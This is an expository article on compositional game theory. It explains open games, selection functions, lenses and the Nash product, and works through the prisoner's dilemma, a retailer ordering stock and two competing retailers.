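# Compositional game theory with open games: building games from parts and finding their equilibria

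## The problem of building a game out of smaller games

Compositional game theory, a field on the border between economics and computer science, studies how to build models of strategic interaction out of smaller models, much as programmers build software out of functions and modules. Its central object is the open game, which represents one piece of an interaction, such as a single person's decision or a whole market, and has connection points where a modeller can attach other pieces. Modellers place pieces side by side when people act at the same time, and end to end when some act after others. A formula then gives the equilibrium condition of the whole game from the conditions of its pieces. *Compositional Game Theory* (Ghani, Hedges and colleagues, 2016; final version 2018) set out the framework.

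Ordinary game theory offers little help in building games out of smaller ones. An analyst writes down and solves a game as a whole, and largely starts again when the situation grows. *Compositionality and String Diagrams for Game Theory* (Hedges, Shprits and colleagues, 2016) contrasts this with software, where a hundred engineers can work on tens of millions of lines of code because each of them can use a component knowing only what it is for. For example, a programmer can call a sorting function, and a colleague can change the sorting method without touching the rest of the program. The paper concedes that its approach looks needlessly complex on a small model. The benefits should appear at large scale, though the difficulty the approach has to overcome already arises with two players and two moves.

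### Players, moves and equilibria

Game theory describes situations in which what each person gets depends on what the others do. Each person, called a player, has a set of moves, and once everyone has moved, the rules of the game determine an outcome. In the standard theory, an outcome is a list of numbers called payoffs, one for each player. Each player prefers outcomes that give them a higher payoff, which need not be money.

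The prisoner's dilemma is the usual first example. Police question two suspects in separate cells, and each can cooperate with the other by keeping silent (C) or defect by informing (D). Ghani and colleagues use the following payoffs, with the first player's number on the left.

| | Second player: C | Second player: D |
|---|---|---|
| **First player: C** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **First player: D** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

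A strategy profile is one strategy for every decision in the game. Here it is a pair of moves, such as (C, D). A best reply is a move that gives a player the highest payoff available while everyone else's strategy stays the same. If the second player cooperates, the first player gets 2 from C and 3 from D. If the second player defects, the first player gets 0 from C and 1 from D. So D is the best reply in both cases, and since the table is symmetric, the same is true for the second player.

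A Nash equilibrium is a strategy profile in which no player gains by changing only their own strategy. The dilemma has exactly one, (D, D), even though both players would be better off at (C, C). The equilibrium is "pure" because nobody picks a move at random. Some games have no pure equilibrium. In matching pennies, each player shows one side of a coin. The first player gets 1 if the sides match, the second gets 1 if they differ, and the loser gets 0. Whichever sides come up, the loser would have done better by showing the other side.

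Both of these games are simultaneous, so nobody sees another player's move before choosing. In a sequential game, some players do, so a strategy has to be a plan, a function from what the player might observe to a move. Suppose the second suspect hears what the first one did. The second suspect now has four strategies, because there are two possible observations and two possible responses to each, and the game has eight strategy profiles instead of four. In the only equilibrium, the first suspect still defects and the second plans to defect whatever the first does.

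### Why the parts do not add up

A modeller who understands single players completely can't always treat a pair of them as one larger maximiser, even if each player maximises a payoff. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a single agent choosing both moves for the benefit of both suspects would pick (C, C), but the pair ends up at (D, D).

The pair cannot always be treated as maximising some other objective, even though one could be chosen to peak at (D, D). In matching pennies with pure strategies, none of the pair's four profiles is stable, whereas a maximiser with four options always has at least one best option, whatever its objective. *Towards compositional game theory*, a doctoral thesis (Hedges, 2016), states the general point that joining two perfect maximisers typically produces a system that does not perfectly maximise.

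Components with the same equilibria can behave differently inside a larger game, so knowing a component's equilibria is not enough to compute those of the larger game. A single round of the suspects' dilemma has only the equilibrium (D, D). If they face it again and again without end, cooperation can become an equilibrium, because a player who defects today may lose the other's cooperation tomorrow. If the table is changed so that D always gives a payoff of 1 and C always gives 0, whatever the other player does, the single round keeps the same best replies and the same lone equilibrium. But however often this game is repeated, nobody chooses C in equilibrium, since no outcome gives a player more than 1 a round and each player can secure that by choosing D.

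Hedges describes such emergent effects as the opposite of compositionality, the principle that a system's behaviour follows from the behaviour of its parts and how they fit together. Because emergent effects do occur in games, a theory has to account for them. The thesis does this by describing what each part does in every environment it could be placed in, as well as what it does alone.

### Selection functions

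For a single player, the tool that does this is the selection function. Let X be the set of moves and R the set of possible outcomes. From one player's point of view, everything else in the situation boils down to a function k: X → R, which gives the outcome that would follow from each move. Theorists call k a context. (For an open game, a context will also include a starting state that the component observes.) A selection function is a rule

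δ: (X → R) → P(X)

where P(X) is the collection of all subsets of X. It takes any context k and returns the set δ(k) of moves that this player would count as good there.

The standard case is argmax, the rule of the payoff maximiser:

argmax(k) = {x in X : k(x) ≥ k(x′) for every x′ in X}.

Argmax returns a set because several moves can tie for best. In *Sequential Games and Optimal Strategies*, Escardó and Oliva give an everyday example that uses minimisation instead. A driver who wants cheap petrol compares the prices at each station and picks the lowest. When the prices change, the driver may go to a different station, but only the price function has changed, not the rule. The driver can use the same rule to choose a hotel.

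Other players follow rules that do not compare numbers at all. Hedges, Oliva and colleagues (2015), in *Higher-Order Game Theory*, adapt an example from Keynes in which three judges vote for contestant A or B and the majority wins. Some of the judges do not care who wins; they only want to have voted for the winner. Moves and outcomes are now the same set, X = R = {A, B}, and such a judge looks for a fixed point of the context, a vote x with k(x) = x:

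fix(k) = {x in X : k(x) = x} if there is such an x, and all of X otherwise.

If the other two judges split, this judge's vote decides the contest, so k(A) = A and k(B) = B, and either vote is good. If the other two both vote A, then k(A) = k(B) = A and only a vote for A is good. Argmax over a ranking of the contestants cannot reproduce this, because in the second case both votes lead to the same winner and a maximiser would be indifferent between them.

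An economist can still describe the example with ordinary payoffs by treating the full list of votes as the outcome and assigning each judge a number for every list. Hedges and colleagues do this for three judges, which gives eight lists, but twenty judges would give more than a million. In this example, the fixed-point rule describes no behaviour that payoffs could not. The rule is short, though, stays the same for any number of judges, and makes clear what the judge wants.

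Equilibrium carries over directly. Take a strategy profile σ in a simultaneous game, and for each player i let k(x) be the outcome when i plays x and everyone else plays as in σ. The profile is an equilibrium if each player's move lies in δ(k), where δ is that player's rule. When every rule is argmax applied to the player's own payoff, this is exactly pure Nash equilibrium. When three judges all use the fixed-point rule, the equilibria are the two unanimous votes. This result depends on the rule applying to moves and not just outcomes. If each judge's rule required only that the winner be a majority choice, all eight profiles would satisfy it, since the winner always is.

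Ghani and colleagues record a best-response relation between strategy profiles, which contains more information than the set of equilibria. A profile σ is related to σ′ when each player's strategy in σ′ is a best response to the other players' strategies in σ. The equilibria are the profiles related to themselves. In the prisoner's dilemma, all four profiles are related only to (D, D), where both players defect.

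Composition is possible because δ is defined for every function k, including functions that the current game never produces. Describing the first suspect as a component that "defects" is accurate inside the dilemma, where only two contexts occur: k(C) = 2 and k(D) = 3 against a cooperator, and k(C) = 0 and k(D) = 1 against a defector. But the description fails when the component is reused in a larger game. If a new piece of the game fines every defector 2, the contexts become k(C) = 2, k(D) = 1 and k(C) = 0, k(D) = −1, and the suspect cooperates in both. Describing the suspect by "argmax" gives the correct behaviour with or without the fine.

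Anything a modeller attaches after the player's move affects the player only through k, so attaching a piece means working out the new k and applying the same δ to it. The effect that looked emergent was already part of the player's response to an environment that contains the other pieces. The voting example includes a context that arises under one rule but not the other. Under majority rule, no combination of the other judges' votes can make a vote for A elect B and a vote for B elect A. Under minority rule, one can, and a judge's selection function already specifies the judge's response. Hedges, Shprits and colleagues call the function k "the secret to achieving compositionality". They liken it to a continuation, which programmers use to represent the rest of a program as a function of the current result.

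The approach has limits. A single function k can stand for all the other players only if they keep their strategies fixed while one player considers a change. This is Nash's test, and Ghani and colleagues acknowledge that it is built into their definition, so a modeller who wants a different notion of a solution has to change the definition. Some results also depend on numerical payoffs and are lost without them. Hedges notes that dominance, the relation by which D beats C whatever the other suspect does, has no general definition once players may follow arbitrary rules. A selection function also describes only one decision, and open games extend it to include what the player saw beforehand and the payoffs that a later part of the game passes back to an earlier one.

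### Where the framework came from

Selection functions came out of logic. Escardó and Oliva were studying bar recursion, a technique from proof theory, and showed in *Selection functions, bar recursion and backward induction* (2010) that it generalises backward induction, the method of solving a sequential game by starting from the last move. Their games were sequential, and their selection functions returned a single move. Oliva gave a doctoral student, Jules Hedges, the task of extending the theory to simultaneous games, and *A generalisation of Nash's theorem with higher-order functionals* (2013) did so. The version that returns a set of moves, which the voting example needs, grew out of the same project. Escardó and Oliva continued to work on sequential games. Their *Higher-order Games with Dependent Types* (2022) covers games in which earlier moves determine which moves are available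 later, and a computer has checked all its proofs.

The other line of work treats a game as a process. Pavlovic (2009), in *A semantical approach to equilibria and rationality*, models a game as something that takes the players' moves and a current position and returns payoffs and a new position, like a program with memory. Each player has a response relation to the others' moves, and an equilibrium is a fixed point of all the responses together. Processes are easy to chain. Selection functions on their own are not, but they specify what counts as a good move in any surroundings. Ghani and colleagues name these two lines of work as their main predecessors.

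Hedges describes how open games were developed in a blog post, *The pre-history of open games*. The economist Viktor Winschel had been arguing that mathematical economics needed a new foundation, and from January to April 2015 Hedges was a visiting student in the economics department at Mannheim, spending every day with Winschel and Philipp Zahn. Following Pavlovic, Hedges tried to define pieces of games that observe a state in one set and output a state in another. The first attempt got the set of strategy profiles and the function that plays them right, but not the payoffs. In a preliminary report of 17 February 2015, payoffs were kept separate from each piece's inputs and outputs, and pieces could not pass them to one another. Hedges then gave every piece two more ends through which payoffs run backwards, and tested candidate definitions by brute force in a Haskell interpreter. One evening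 only the candidate Hedges thought least likely was left, and the next morning it worked. Hedges says in the post that much of this account is from memory. The 2016 thesis supports the main point, describing an intense two weeks in February 2015 in which working programs came before any written definitions.

Publication took longer, and a conference rejected the first version, by Hedges alone, mostly as too preliminary. Neil Ghani joined and rewrote it, and a journal's special issue asked for major revisions to that version, which Hedges counts as a rejection. The string-diagram paper, which explains the framework to economists through pictures of boxes and wires, appeared in April 2016. Winschel and Zahn became co-authors of the main paper, and the 2018 Symposium on Logic in Computer Science accepted a text that shared no sentence with the earlier one. In the post, Hedges still finds open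 games hard to explain and considers the strategy profiles and the play function the only intuitive part of the definition.

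## Describing one component as an open game

The payoffs are the hard part of an open game, and an example makes them easier to follow. Suppose a retailer sees a wholesale price p of 2 or 5 per unit and decides to buy q = 0, 1 or 2 units. Consumers then pay the retailer a total of 0, 6 or 9 respectively, and the retailer pays the supplier p·q. A modeller may later want to add a supplier who sets the price, or a rival who sells to the same consumers, so the description has to allow for both.

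The modeller first lists what passes between the retailer and everyone else. Ghani and colleagues use four sets for this and write the type of an open game as G: (X, S) → (Y, R), where (X, S) is the left end and (Y, R) is the right end.

| Set | What it contains | For the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| X, observations | what the component sees before it acts | the wholesale price, 2 or 5 |
| Y, moves | what the component puts out for others to see | the quantity, 0, 1 or 2 |
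| R, utility | what comes back to the component as a result | the revenue from consumers |
| S, coutility | what the component hands back to earlier components | the payment to the supplier |

Observations enter at the left and moves leave at the right. Utility enters at the right and coutility leaves at the left, against the direction of time. In slides for a 2018 talk, Hedges describes X and Y as physical information and R and S as counterfactual information, which people reason about before it exists. For example, a supplier choosing a price has not yet been paid, but can work out what payment each price would bring. When nothing passes through one of the four connections, the modeller uses the one-element set 1 = {*} for it.

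### The definition

With the ends in place, an open game G: (X, S) → (Y, R) consists of four parts:

- Σ, a set of strategy profiles. These are all the combinations of plans that the players inside G could follow.
- P: Σ × X → Y, the play function. It takes a strategy profile and an observation and returns the resulting move.
- C: Σ × X × R → S, the coplay function. It takes a strategy profile, an observation and the utility that came back, and returns the coutility for earlier components.
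- B: X × (Y → R) → Rel(Σ), the best-response function. It takes a context (x, k), where x is an observation and k gives the utility of every possible move, and returns the best-response relation for that context, which again pairs σ with σ′ when each part of σ′ is a best reply to σ. Rel(Σ) is the collection of all relations on Σ.

Utility appears in two forms. C takes a single value r, the utility that the actual move brought. B takes the whole function k, because checking whether a move was best requires knowing what utility the other moves would have brought. P takes neither, since a strategy already specifies a move for each observation, and B checks whether that move was a good one.

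For the retailer, a strategy τ is a function from prices to quantities. There are three possible quantities for each of two prices, so Σ has nine elements. The other parts are:

P(τ, p) = τ(p)

C(τ, p, r) = p·τ(p)

(τ, τ′) is in B(p, k) exactly when τ′(p) maximises k(q) − p·q over q in {0, 1, 2}.

The coplay function C does not depend on r because the supplier gets the same payment whatever consumers spend. If the contract also gave the supplier a tenth of the revenue, C would be p·τ(p) + r/10.

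The consumers described at the start correspond to one particular k, with k(0) = 0, k(1) = 6 and k(2) = 9. Subtracting the wholesale cost gives the retailer's profits.

| Units bought | Revenue | Profit at p = 2 | Profit at p = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 9 | 5 | −1 |

The retailer should buy two units at the low price and one at the high price. However, B evaluates a strategy only at the price in the context. In the context (2, k), a strategy τ′ is a best response whenever τ′(2) = 2, whatever it does at price 5, so three of the nine strategies are best responses. One of them also buys two units at price 5, which would lose money. Nash equilibrium also allows bad plans for situations that do not arise, and this becomes a problem when a player can use such a plan as a threat.

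### Two mistakes about payoffs

Modellers easily confuse the utility a component receives with the coutility it returns. At price 2, the component receives revenue of 9 from the right as utility and returns a payment of 4 to the left as coutility. The profit of 5 appears only inside B, where it determines what the retailer wants. If a modeller returns the profit as coutility by mistake, a supplier who expects the retailer to respond well will compare 5 at the low price with 1 at the high price, and choose the low one. The supplier should instead compare payments of 4 and 5 and, without costs, choose the high price. The faulty model's types still match and it still has an equilibrium, so neither check reveals the mistake.

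People who work on open games also find S hard to explain. Hedges and colleagues, in their string-diagram paper, call it the hardest part of the definition to understand, and Bolt, Hedges and Zahn (2019), in *Bayesian open games*, call it "the most mysterious" of the four types. Economists have a similar concept, the continuation payoff, which is the amount a player will eventually get if play passes through a given point. Capucci (2021), in the lecture slides *Games with players*, identifies coutility with this payoff. Someone who uses backward induction works out these payoffs and passes them back to earlier moves without naming that step, which the coplay function makes explicit.

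In an example from Ghani and colleagues, someone who has just received a bonus gives money to a friend who knows about champagne and asks for a bottle. The friend sees the bonus and the money, buys something from a shop that the model leaves unspecified, and brings back a bottle. The bottle is utility for the person who asked and coutility for the friend's component. What the friend gets from the errand is a separate quantity. Here S could be a set of types of wine, so coutility need not be a number.

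The other mistake is to fix a payoff function inside a component that should receive it from outside. A modeller could write the revenues 0, 6 and 9 directly into B and drop the right end, which gives the retailer type ({2, 5}, ℝ) → (1, 1), where ℝ is the set of real numbers. This is a good model of a retailer whose consumers will never change. But if the modeller keeps Y and R and lets B ignore k, the component still fits wherever the open version does and gives wrong answers when k changes. Suppose a competitor opens nearby and revenues fall to 0, 4 and 5. Profits are now 0, 2 and 1 at price 2, and 0, −1 and −5 at price 5, so the retailer should buy one unit at the low price and none at the high price. The open version gives this result as soon as k changes, while the version with fixed revenues still buys two and one. If the competitor is itself a player whose quantity affects the retailer's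 revenue, k depends on the competitor's strategy, so no fixed list of revenues can be right.

The component calculates the wholesale cost p·q itself because that cost is a term of the retailer's contract. If a bank or a tax office in the model could alter the payment, the modeller should move that calculation outside the component too.

### The basic components

Ghani and colleagues put no conditions on the four parts of an open game. The definition allows a function B that counts every strategy as a best response, one that counts none, or one that mistakenly has the retailer minimise profit. Writing B by hand for a large component is therefore risky. In practice, modellers write B for a few basic components and use the rules for joining them to derive it for larger ones.

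The only basic component that involves any choice is the decision, in which one agent observes something in X and picks a move in Y to maximise a real number. Its type is D: (X, 1) → (Y, ℝ), and its parts are:

Σ = the set of all functions from X to Y

P(σ, x) = σ(x)

C(σ, x, r) = *

(σ, σ′) is in B(x, k) exactly when σ′(x) ∈ argmax k.

The old strategy σ does not appear in the last line because it represents what the other players are doing, and a component with one decision has no other players. The coplay function returns only the placeholder *, so a decision passes nothing back to earlier components. According to Hedges and colleagues, "Players never generate coutilities, but outcome functions do", so the retailer, who returns a payment, must be modelled as a decision combined with a function that computes the payment.

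Replacing argmax with any selection function δ models the decision of an agent with other aims. The type becomes (X, 1) → (Y, R) for any set R, and the condition becomes σ′(x) ∈ δ(k). For instance, when δ is the fixed-point rule, the decision describes one of the judges in the voting example, where Y and R are both {A, B}.

The remaining basic components contain no players. Ghani and colleagues call a component strategically trivial when it has exactly one strategy profile, *, and (*, *) belongs to B(x, k) for every context. A calculation therefore always counts as being in equilibrium. Hedges (2019), in *The game semantics of game theory*, explains that Nash equilibrium is defined negatively, so a profile fails only if some player would gain by deviating, and a component without players has nobody who could. A profile of a joined game is an equilibrium only if it satisfies the equilibrium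 condition of every component, so a tax calculation whose condition could never be satisfied would leave the whole economy without an equilibrium.

Any two functions f: X → Y and g: R → S give a strategically trivial component (f, g): (X, S) → (Y, R), with P(*, x) = f(x) and C(*, x, r) = g(r). Often one of the two functions does nothing. If g does nothing, the component only applies f to information moving forwards. For example, a delivery charge of 1 per unit turns a wholesale price of 2 into the price of 3 that the retailer sees. If f does nothing, the component only applies g to payoffs moving backwards, such as a tax of one fifth on an agent's earnings, where g(r) = 0.8r. The same function can be used in either direction. Currency conversion, for example, applies to prices on their way to a buyer and to income on its way back to a seller.

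The last basic component is the counit, which connects the two directions. For a set X it has type ε: (X, X) → (1, 1), with

P(*, x) = * and C(*, x, *) = x.

A counit takes in a value at the left and returns the same value at the left as a payoff. To give the retailer the consumers described at the start, a modeller applies the revenue function to the quantity q, which produces an ordinary forward value such as 9. The modeller then attaches a counit, which makes that 9 the revenue the retailer was reasoning about when choosing q. Bolt and colleagues merge these two steps by defining, for any function f: X → S, a counit with type (X, S) → (1, 1) and coplay function f, so the whole payoff table of a game becomes one component.

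No component does the reverse. Such a component would have type (1, 1) → (X, X), and its play function P would have to output a value x equal to the payoff that later arrives from the right. But P has no access to that payoff and can only output a constant, which would usually differ from it. This is why, in string diagrams of games, a wire can turn from forwards to backwards but never from backwards to forwards.

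### Lenses

Some calculations need more than a pair (f, g). The fine of 2 on a suspect who defects is a calculation on payoffs, but g sees only the payoff r and cannot tell whether the suspect defected. The backward function needs to see what went forwards as well. A pair of functions

v: X → Y and u: X × R → S

is a lens from (X, S) to (Y, R). For the fine, X and Y are both {C, D}, and R and S are both the real numbers. The forward function v passes the move on unchanged, and the backward function is u(C, r) = r and u(D, r) = r − 2.

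Lenses come from databases, as Bolt and colleagues explain. A clerk can correct a customer's address without seeing the full customer file. The view function v extracts the address from the file. After the clerk edits it, the update function u takes the original file and the new address and returns the corrected file. In this setting, the new address must have the same type as the old one, and the corrected file must have the same type as the original. Games drop both requirements, so a price can go forwards and money can come back.

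Two lenses with matching ends join to form one. Suppose (v, u) goes from (X, S) to (Y, R) and (v′, u′) goes from (Y, R) to (Z, Q). The combined forward function sends x to v′(v(x)). The combined backward function sends x and a value q in Q to

u(x, u′(v(x), q)).

It first uses v to find out which y occurred, then passes q back through the later lens to get a value in R, and passes that value through the earlier lens. Programmers can implement this in a few lines. The CyberCat Institute's *Build Your Own Open Games Engine Bootcamp* (2024), a Haskell tutorial, calls v the forward pass and u the backward pass, and notes that the types leave only one sensible way to write the combination.

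For each strategy profile σ, the play function P of an open game becomes a function from X to Y and the coplay function C becomes a function from X × R to S, and together they form a lens. An open game is therefore a set Σ, a lens for each σ in Σ, and a best-response relation for each context. This is the 2018 definition with its first three parts grouped differently. The retailer has nine strategies and so nine lenses. The sensible strategy, buying two units at price 2 and one at price 5, gives the lens with v(2) = 2, v(5) = 1, u(2, r) = 4 and u(5, r) = 5. The strategy of always buying one unit gives v(2) = v(5) = 1, u(2, r) = 2 and u(5, r) = 5.

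Both parts of a context can also be written as lenses. An observation x is a lens from (1, 1) to (X, S), which outputs x and ignores whatever comes back. A function k: Y → R is a lens from (Y, R) to (1, 1), which takes in a move and returns its utility. Attaching something to the right of a component means composing lenses. For example, composing the fine with a suspect's old context gives the new context in which silence is the better move. Bolt and colleagues regard this match as the first sign that lenses were more than a convenient notation.

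A lens by itself is also an open game without players, and Hedges notes that the lenses and the zero-player open games correspond one to one. This makes it possible to assemble the retailer from basic parts. One copy of the price goes to a decision, which picks q. Both p and q then go to an accounting lens, which passes q on to the consumers. When revenue r comes back, the lens splits it in two:

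u((p, q), r) = (r − p·q, p·q).

The first number is the profit, which goes to the decision as its utility. The second is the payment, which passes the decision and goes to the left end, where a supplier can receive it. The decision maximises k(q) − p·q, and the assembled component has the same Σ, P, C and B written by hand earlier. In this form the modeller never writes a best-response condition, and a mix-up between profit and payment would show as two entries in the wrong order.

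Lenses also make it easier to compare the definitions in the literature. The string-diagram paper by Hedges and colleagues replaces B with an equilibrium function that returns the set of equilibria for each context. *A Category Theoretic Approach to Approximate Game Theory* (2025) does the same, and describes an open game as a family of lenses, each with a test for whether its strategy profile is in equilibrium in a given context. A decision's strategy σ passes this test when σ(x) ∈ argmax k. The equilibrium version is shorter and is enough to find the equilibria of a joined game, but it doesn't give the best replies to profiles that fail the test.

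The CyberCat Institute teaches a later version that treats strategies as an input to a single lens. One extra wire brings in a strategy, another carries out a reward for the player who chose it, and a selection function on those wires determines which strategies are good. Capucci calls the lens the arena and keeps it separate from the players, which helps when one player acts in several places. If P and C return random results, the pair of functions no longer composes properly, so Bolt and colleagues use a more general kind of lens.

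### A System facing its Environment

Capucci warns that a single open game makes little sense to someone who thinks in terms of ordinary games until it is combined with others. Hedges offers a way to read a single open game as a game in its own right. The idea comes from game semantics, a branch of logic that explains proofs and programs as dialogues between two sides. Here one side, the System, is the open game, and the other, the Environment, is everything outside it.

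The two sides make four moves. The Environment chooses an observation from X, and the System answers with a move from Y. The Environment then chooses a utility from R, and the System returns a coutility from S. For the retailer and the original consumers, the four moves could be price 2, quantity 2, revenue 9 and payment 4. A strategy for the System is a lens, since it gives a response to each x and then to each r. A context (x, k) is a strategy for the Environment, since x is the opening move and k gives the choice of r after every possible y.

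Hedges adds a winning condition. The System wins if its players are in a Nash equilibrium for the Environment's strategy, and the Environment tries to prevent this. The four moves alone do not determine the winner. Suppose the Environment's plan had been to pay 20 for one unit and 9 for two. The dialogue of price 2, quantity 2, revenue 9 and payment 4 would be the same, but the System would lose, because the retailer would have made a profit of 5 when it could have made 18 by buying one unit. Whether a move is optimal depends on how the Environment would have responded to other moves, which is also why B takes a function k.

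In realistic components, the System rarely has a strategy profile that wins against every Environment. The retailer has none, because at price 2 the only good quantity is 0 against consumers who pay nothing and 2 against the original consumers. Modellers therefore look for profiles that win against a particular context. Components without players are the exception, since the System wins by default.

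Each player can also be treated as the System, with the other players in the Environment. Hedges takes this idea from Samson Abramsky, a founder of game semantics, whose example is a conversation among Tom, Tim and Tony. From Tom's point of view, Tom is the System and the other two are the Environment, while from Tim's point of view, Tim is the System. The Environment is hostile only in the logic. A supplier or a crowd of consumers has its own aims and no interest in keeping the retailer out of equilibrium, and Hedges acknowledges that winning is not a concept in game theory.

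The order of the four moves reflects the rule that P cannot use r, since the System must commit to y before it learns its utility. Hedges also explores dropping this rule, using functions that may fail to return an answer. Counits can then run in both directions, and a modeller can write a version of matching pennies in which each player's choice depends on the other's. Each player has a reason to wait to see the other's coin, and if both wait, neither ever moves.

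## Combining components that move at the same time

When two players choose simultaneously, each player's payoff can depend on both moves. A component's best-response condition covers only its own moves, so combining two components side by side requires splitting their shared payoff function into a separate context for each. The Nash product, written ⊗, does this by evaluating each component with the other's play held fixed.

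### The product of two selection functions

Let s be the selection function of a player with moves X and payoffs R, and let t be the selection function of a player with moves X′ and payoffs R′. Their shared payoff function takes a pair of moves and returns a pair of payoffs, so it has type f: X × X′ → R × R′. Write π₀ for the operation that keeps the first entry of a pair and π₁ for the one that keeps the second. Ghani (2025), in *A Category Theoretic Approach to Compositional Approximation in Game Theory*, defines the Nash product s ⊗ t by

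(x, x′) ∈ (s ⊗ t)f exactly when x ∈ s(π₀f(−, x′)) and x′ ∈ t(π₁f(x, −)).

In f(−, x′), the dash stands for the first player's move. The function maps each move to both players' payoffs when the second player plays x′. Then π₀ discards the second player's payoff, leaving a function from X to R, which is the kind of context that s accepts.

The result is also a selection function, but it selects pairs of moves, so a modeller can combine it with a third player in the same way. For two payoff maximisers, Ghani writes Nash = argmax ⊗ argmax. Nash equilibrium therefore follows from a rule for single players and a way of combining them, rather than being a separate assumption.

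The same operation has had other names. In *Backward Induction for Repeated Games*, Hedges (2018) introduced a version in which both players receive the same outcome, and called it the sum of selection functions. Escardó and Oliva's "product of selection functions" is a different operation, for players who move in turn and see all the earlier moves. Hedges chose "sum" hoping that the two operations would fit together algebraically. *Translating Extensive Form Games to Open Games with Agency* (2021) uses the name Nash product.

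### The prisoner's dilemma, profile by profile

In the prisoner's dilemma, f is the payoff table and both players use argmax. The first player's context is k₁ = π₀f(−, x′), and the second player's context is k₂ = π₁f(x, −).

To test whether (C, C) is an equilibrium, we first fix the second player's move at C. The first player gets k₁(C) = 2 from cooperating and k₁(D) = 3 from defecting, so argmax k₁ = {D}. The first player's move, C, is not in this set, which is enough to rule out (C, C). The second player's move fails too, because that player's context has the same payoffs.

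To test (D, D), we fix the second player's move at D. Then k₁(C) = 0 and k₁(D) = 1, so argmax k₁ = {D}, which contains the first player's move. The second player has the same context, so (D, D) is an equilibrium.

| Profile | First player's context | Second player's context | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (C, C) | k₁(C) = 2, k₁(D) = 3 | k₂(C) = 2, k₂(D) = 3 | both moves fail |
| (C, D) | k₁(C) = 0, k₁(D) = 1 | k₂(C) = 2, k₂(D) = 3 | first player's move fails |
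| (D, C) | k₁(C) = 2, k₁(D) = 3 | k₂(C) = 0, k₂(D) = 1 | second player's move fails |
| (D, D) | k₁(C) = 0, k₁(D) = 1 | k₂(C) = 0, k₂(D) = 1 | passes |

Hedges wrote the operation as a short Haskell program that tries every pair of moves, and for this game it returned only (D, D).

The definition keeps the second suspect's move, x′, the same in k₁(C) and k₁(D), because a suspect in a separate cell cannot change the other's move by changing their own. The usual error is to let x′ change during the test, for example by assuming that two suspects in the same position will do the same thing. The test then compares the 2 that each gets at (C, C) with the 1 that each gets at (D, D), so (C, C) seems to pass and (D, D) seems to fail. This comparison treats the pair as one agent who controls both moves. If the second suspect could see the first one's move and react to it, the reaction would belong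 in the first suspect's context, but the game would then be sequential.

### Two open games side by side

Open games can also observe something before they act and hand something back afterwards, so their product needs more parts. Take G₁: (X₁, S₁) → (Y₁, R₁) and G₂: (X₂, S₂) → (Y₂, R₂). Ghani and colleagues define a game

G₁ ⊗ G₂: (X₁ × X₂, S₁ × S₂) → (Y₁ × Y₂, R₁ × R₂)

whose strategy profiles are pairs (σ₁, σ₂). The play and coplay functions work on each side separately:

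P((σ₁, σ₂), (x₁, x₂)) = (P₁(σ₁, x₁), P₂(σ₂, x₂))

C((σ₁, σ₂), (x₁, x₂), (r₁, r₂)) = (C₁(σ₁, x₁, r₁), C₂(σ₂, x₂, r₂)).

All the interaction between the two sides is in the best-response function. The context of the product consists of a pair of observations (x₁, x₂) and a function k: Y₁ × Y₂ → R₁ × R₂. But the best-response function of G₁ needs an observation in X₁ and a function from Y₁ to R₁. The observation is x₁. To get the function, the modeller has to fill the second place of k with a move by G₂, and the move that G₂ makes under the current profile is P₂(σ₂, x₂). Doing the same for the other side gives

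k₁(y₁) = π₀(k(y₁, P₂(σ₂, x₂)))

k₂(y₂) = π₁(k(P₁(σ₁, x₁), y₂)).

The pair (σ₁′, σ₂′) is then a best response to (σ₁, σ₂) exactly when

(σ₁, σ₁′) ∈ B₁(x₁, k₁) and (σ₂, σ₂′) ∈ B₂(x₂, k₂).

Bolt and colleagues call the contexts that the two sides face "local contexts".

The retailer from earlier now has a rival of the same kind, who sells to the same consumers. Each retailer sees its own wholesale price, 2 or 5, and buys up to two units. Consumers pay 7.5 − 1.5Q per unit when the two retailers sell Q units in total. If the rival sells nothing, the first retailer's revenues from selling zero, one and two units are 0, 6 and 9, as before. If the rival sells anything, the revenues from one and two units are lower.

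| Rival sells | First retailer's revenue from 0, 1 and 2 units | Best quantity at price 2 | Best quantity at price 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 6, 9 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 0, 4.5, 6 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0, 3, 3 | 1 | 0 |

Each row of revenues is one possible k₁. If both retailers face a price of 2, the only equilibrium is for each to buy one unit. If the first faces a price of 2 and its rival faces 5, the first buys two units and the rival buys none.

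The first retailer sees the same price in both cases, but its best quantity differs because the rival's price affects k₁ through P₂(σ₂, x₂). The product uses the rival's actual purchase to evaluate the first retailer's choice, even though the first retailer never sees the rival's price. Modelling a retailer who is unsure about that price requires probabilities, which this version of open games lacks.

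The product's coutility is a pair of payments, one from each retailer. In the case with different prices, the payments are 4 and 0. If both retailers buy from one supplier, the modeller adds another component that sums the payments.

### Closing the game with a counit

The two suspects observe nothing, so each suspect's choice is a decision of type (1, 1) → ({C, D}, ℝ). The product of the two decisions has type (1, 1) → ({C, D}², ℝ²). Its right end is open, meaning no payoffs are attached yet, and it has a best-response relation for every possible payoff table. The same component can therefore be used in both the prisoner's dilemma and matching pennies.

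To fix one table q, Ghani and colleagues attach a component that applies q to the outgoing moves, followed by a counit for ℝ². If the profile is (C, D), q turns the two moves into the pair (0, 3), and the counit sends this pair back as utility, with 0 going to the first decision and 3 to the second. The attached pieces contain no players, so their only effect is to set k equal to q.

A modeller could also attach the counit to the moves and apply q to them in the backward direction. Ghani and colleagues show that both arrangements give the same game.

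The result is a closed game, (1, 1) → (1, 1). It has a single context (*, *), so its best-response function reduces to one relation on the four profiles. Each profile is related only to (D, D), as in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma.

Closing a game hides how many players it has. Ghani and colleagues treat two open games as equal if a one-to-one matching between their strategy profiles preserves play, coplay and best responses. By this definition, the closed prisoner's dilemma equals a game in which one player picks a number from 1 to 4 and receives that number as a payoff, because both games have four profiles, one of which is the only best response to every profile. They regard this as a technical side effect, which finer ways of comparing games avoid.

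### Any number of players

Suppose n players choose simultaneously from the sets X₁, …, Xₙ. Let Dᵢ be the decision of player i, who observes nothing and maximises a real number. Ghani and colleagues prove that the product

D₁ ⊗ D₂ ⊗ … ⊗ Dₙ: (1, 1) → (X₁ × … × Xₙ, ℝⁿ)

has the same strategy profiles as the ordinary n-player game, and that for every payoff function q, its relation B(*, q) is exactly that game's best-response relation. Its fixed points are therefore the pure Nash equilibria. The theorem covers the whole relation, so the two descriptions also agree about the best replies to profiles that are not equilibria.

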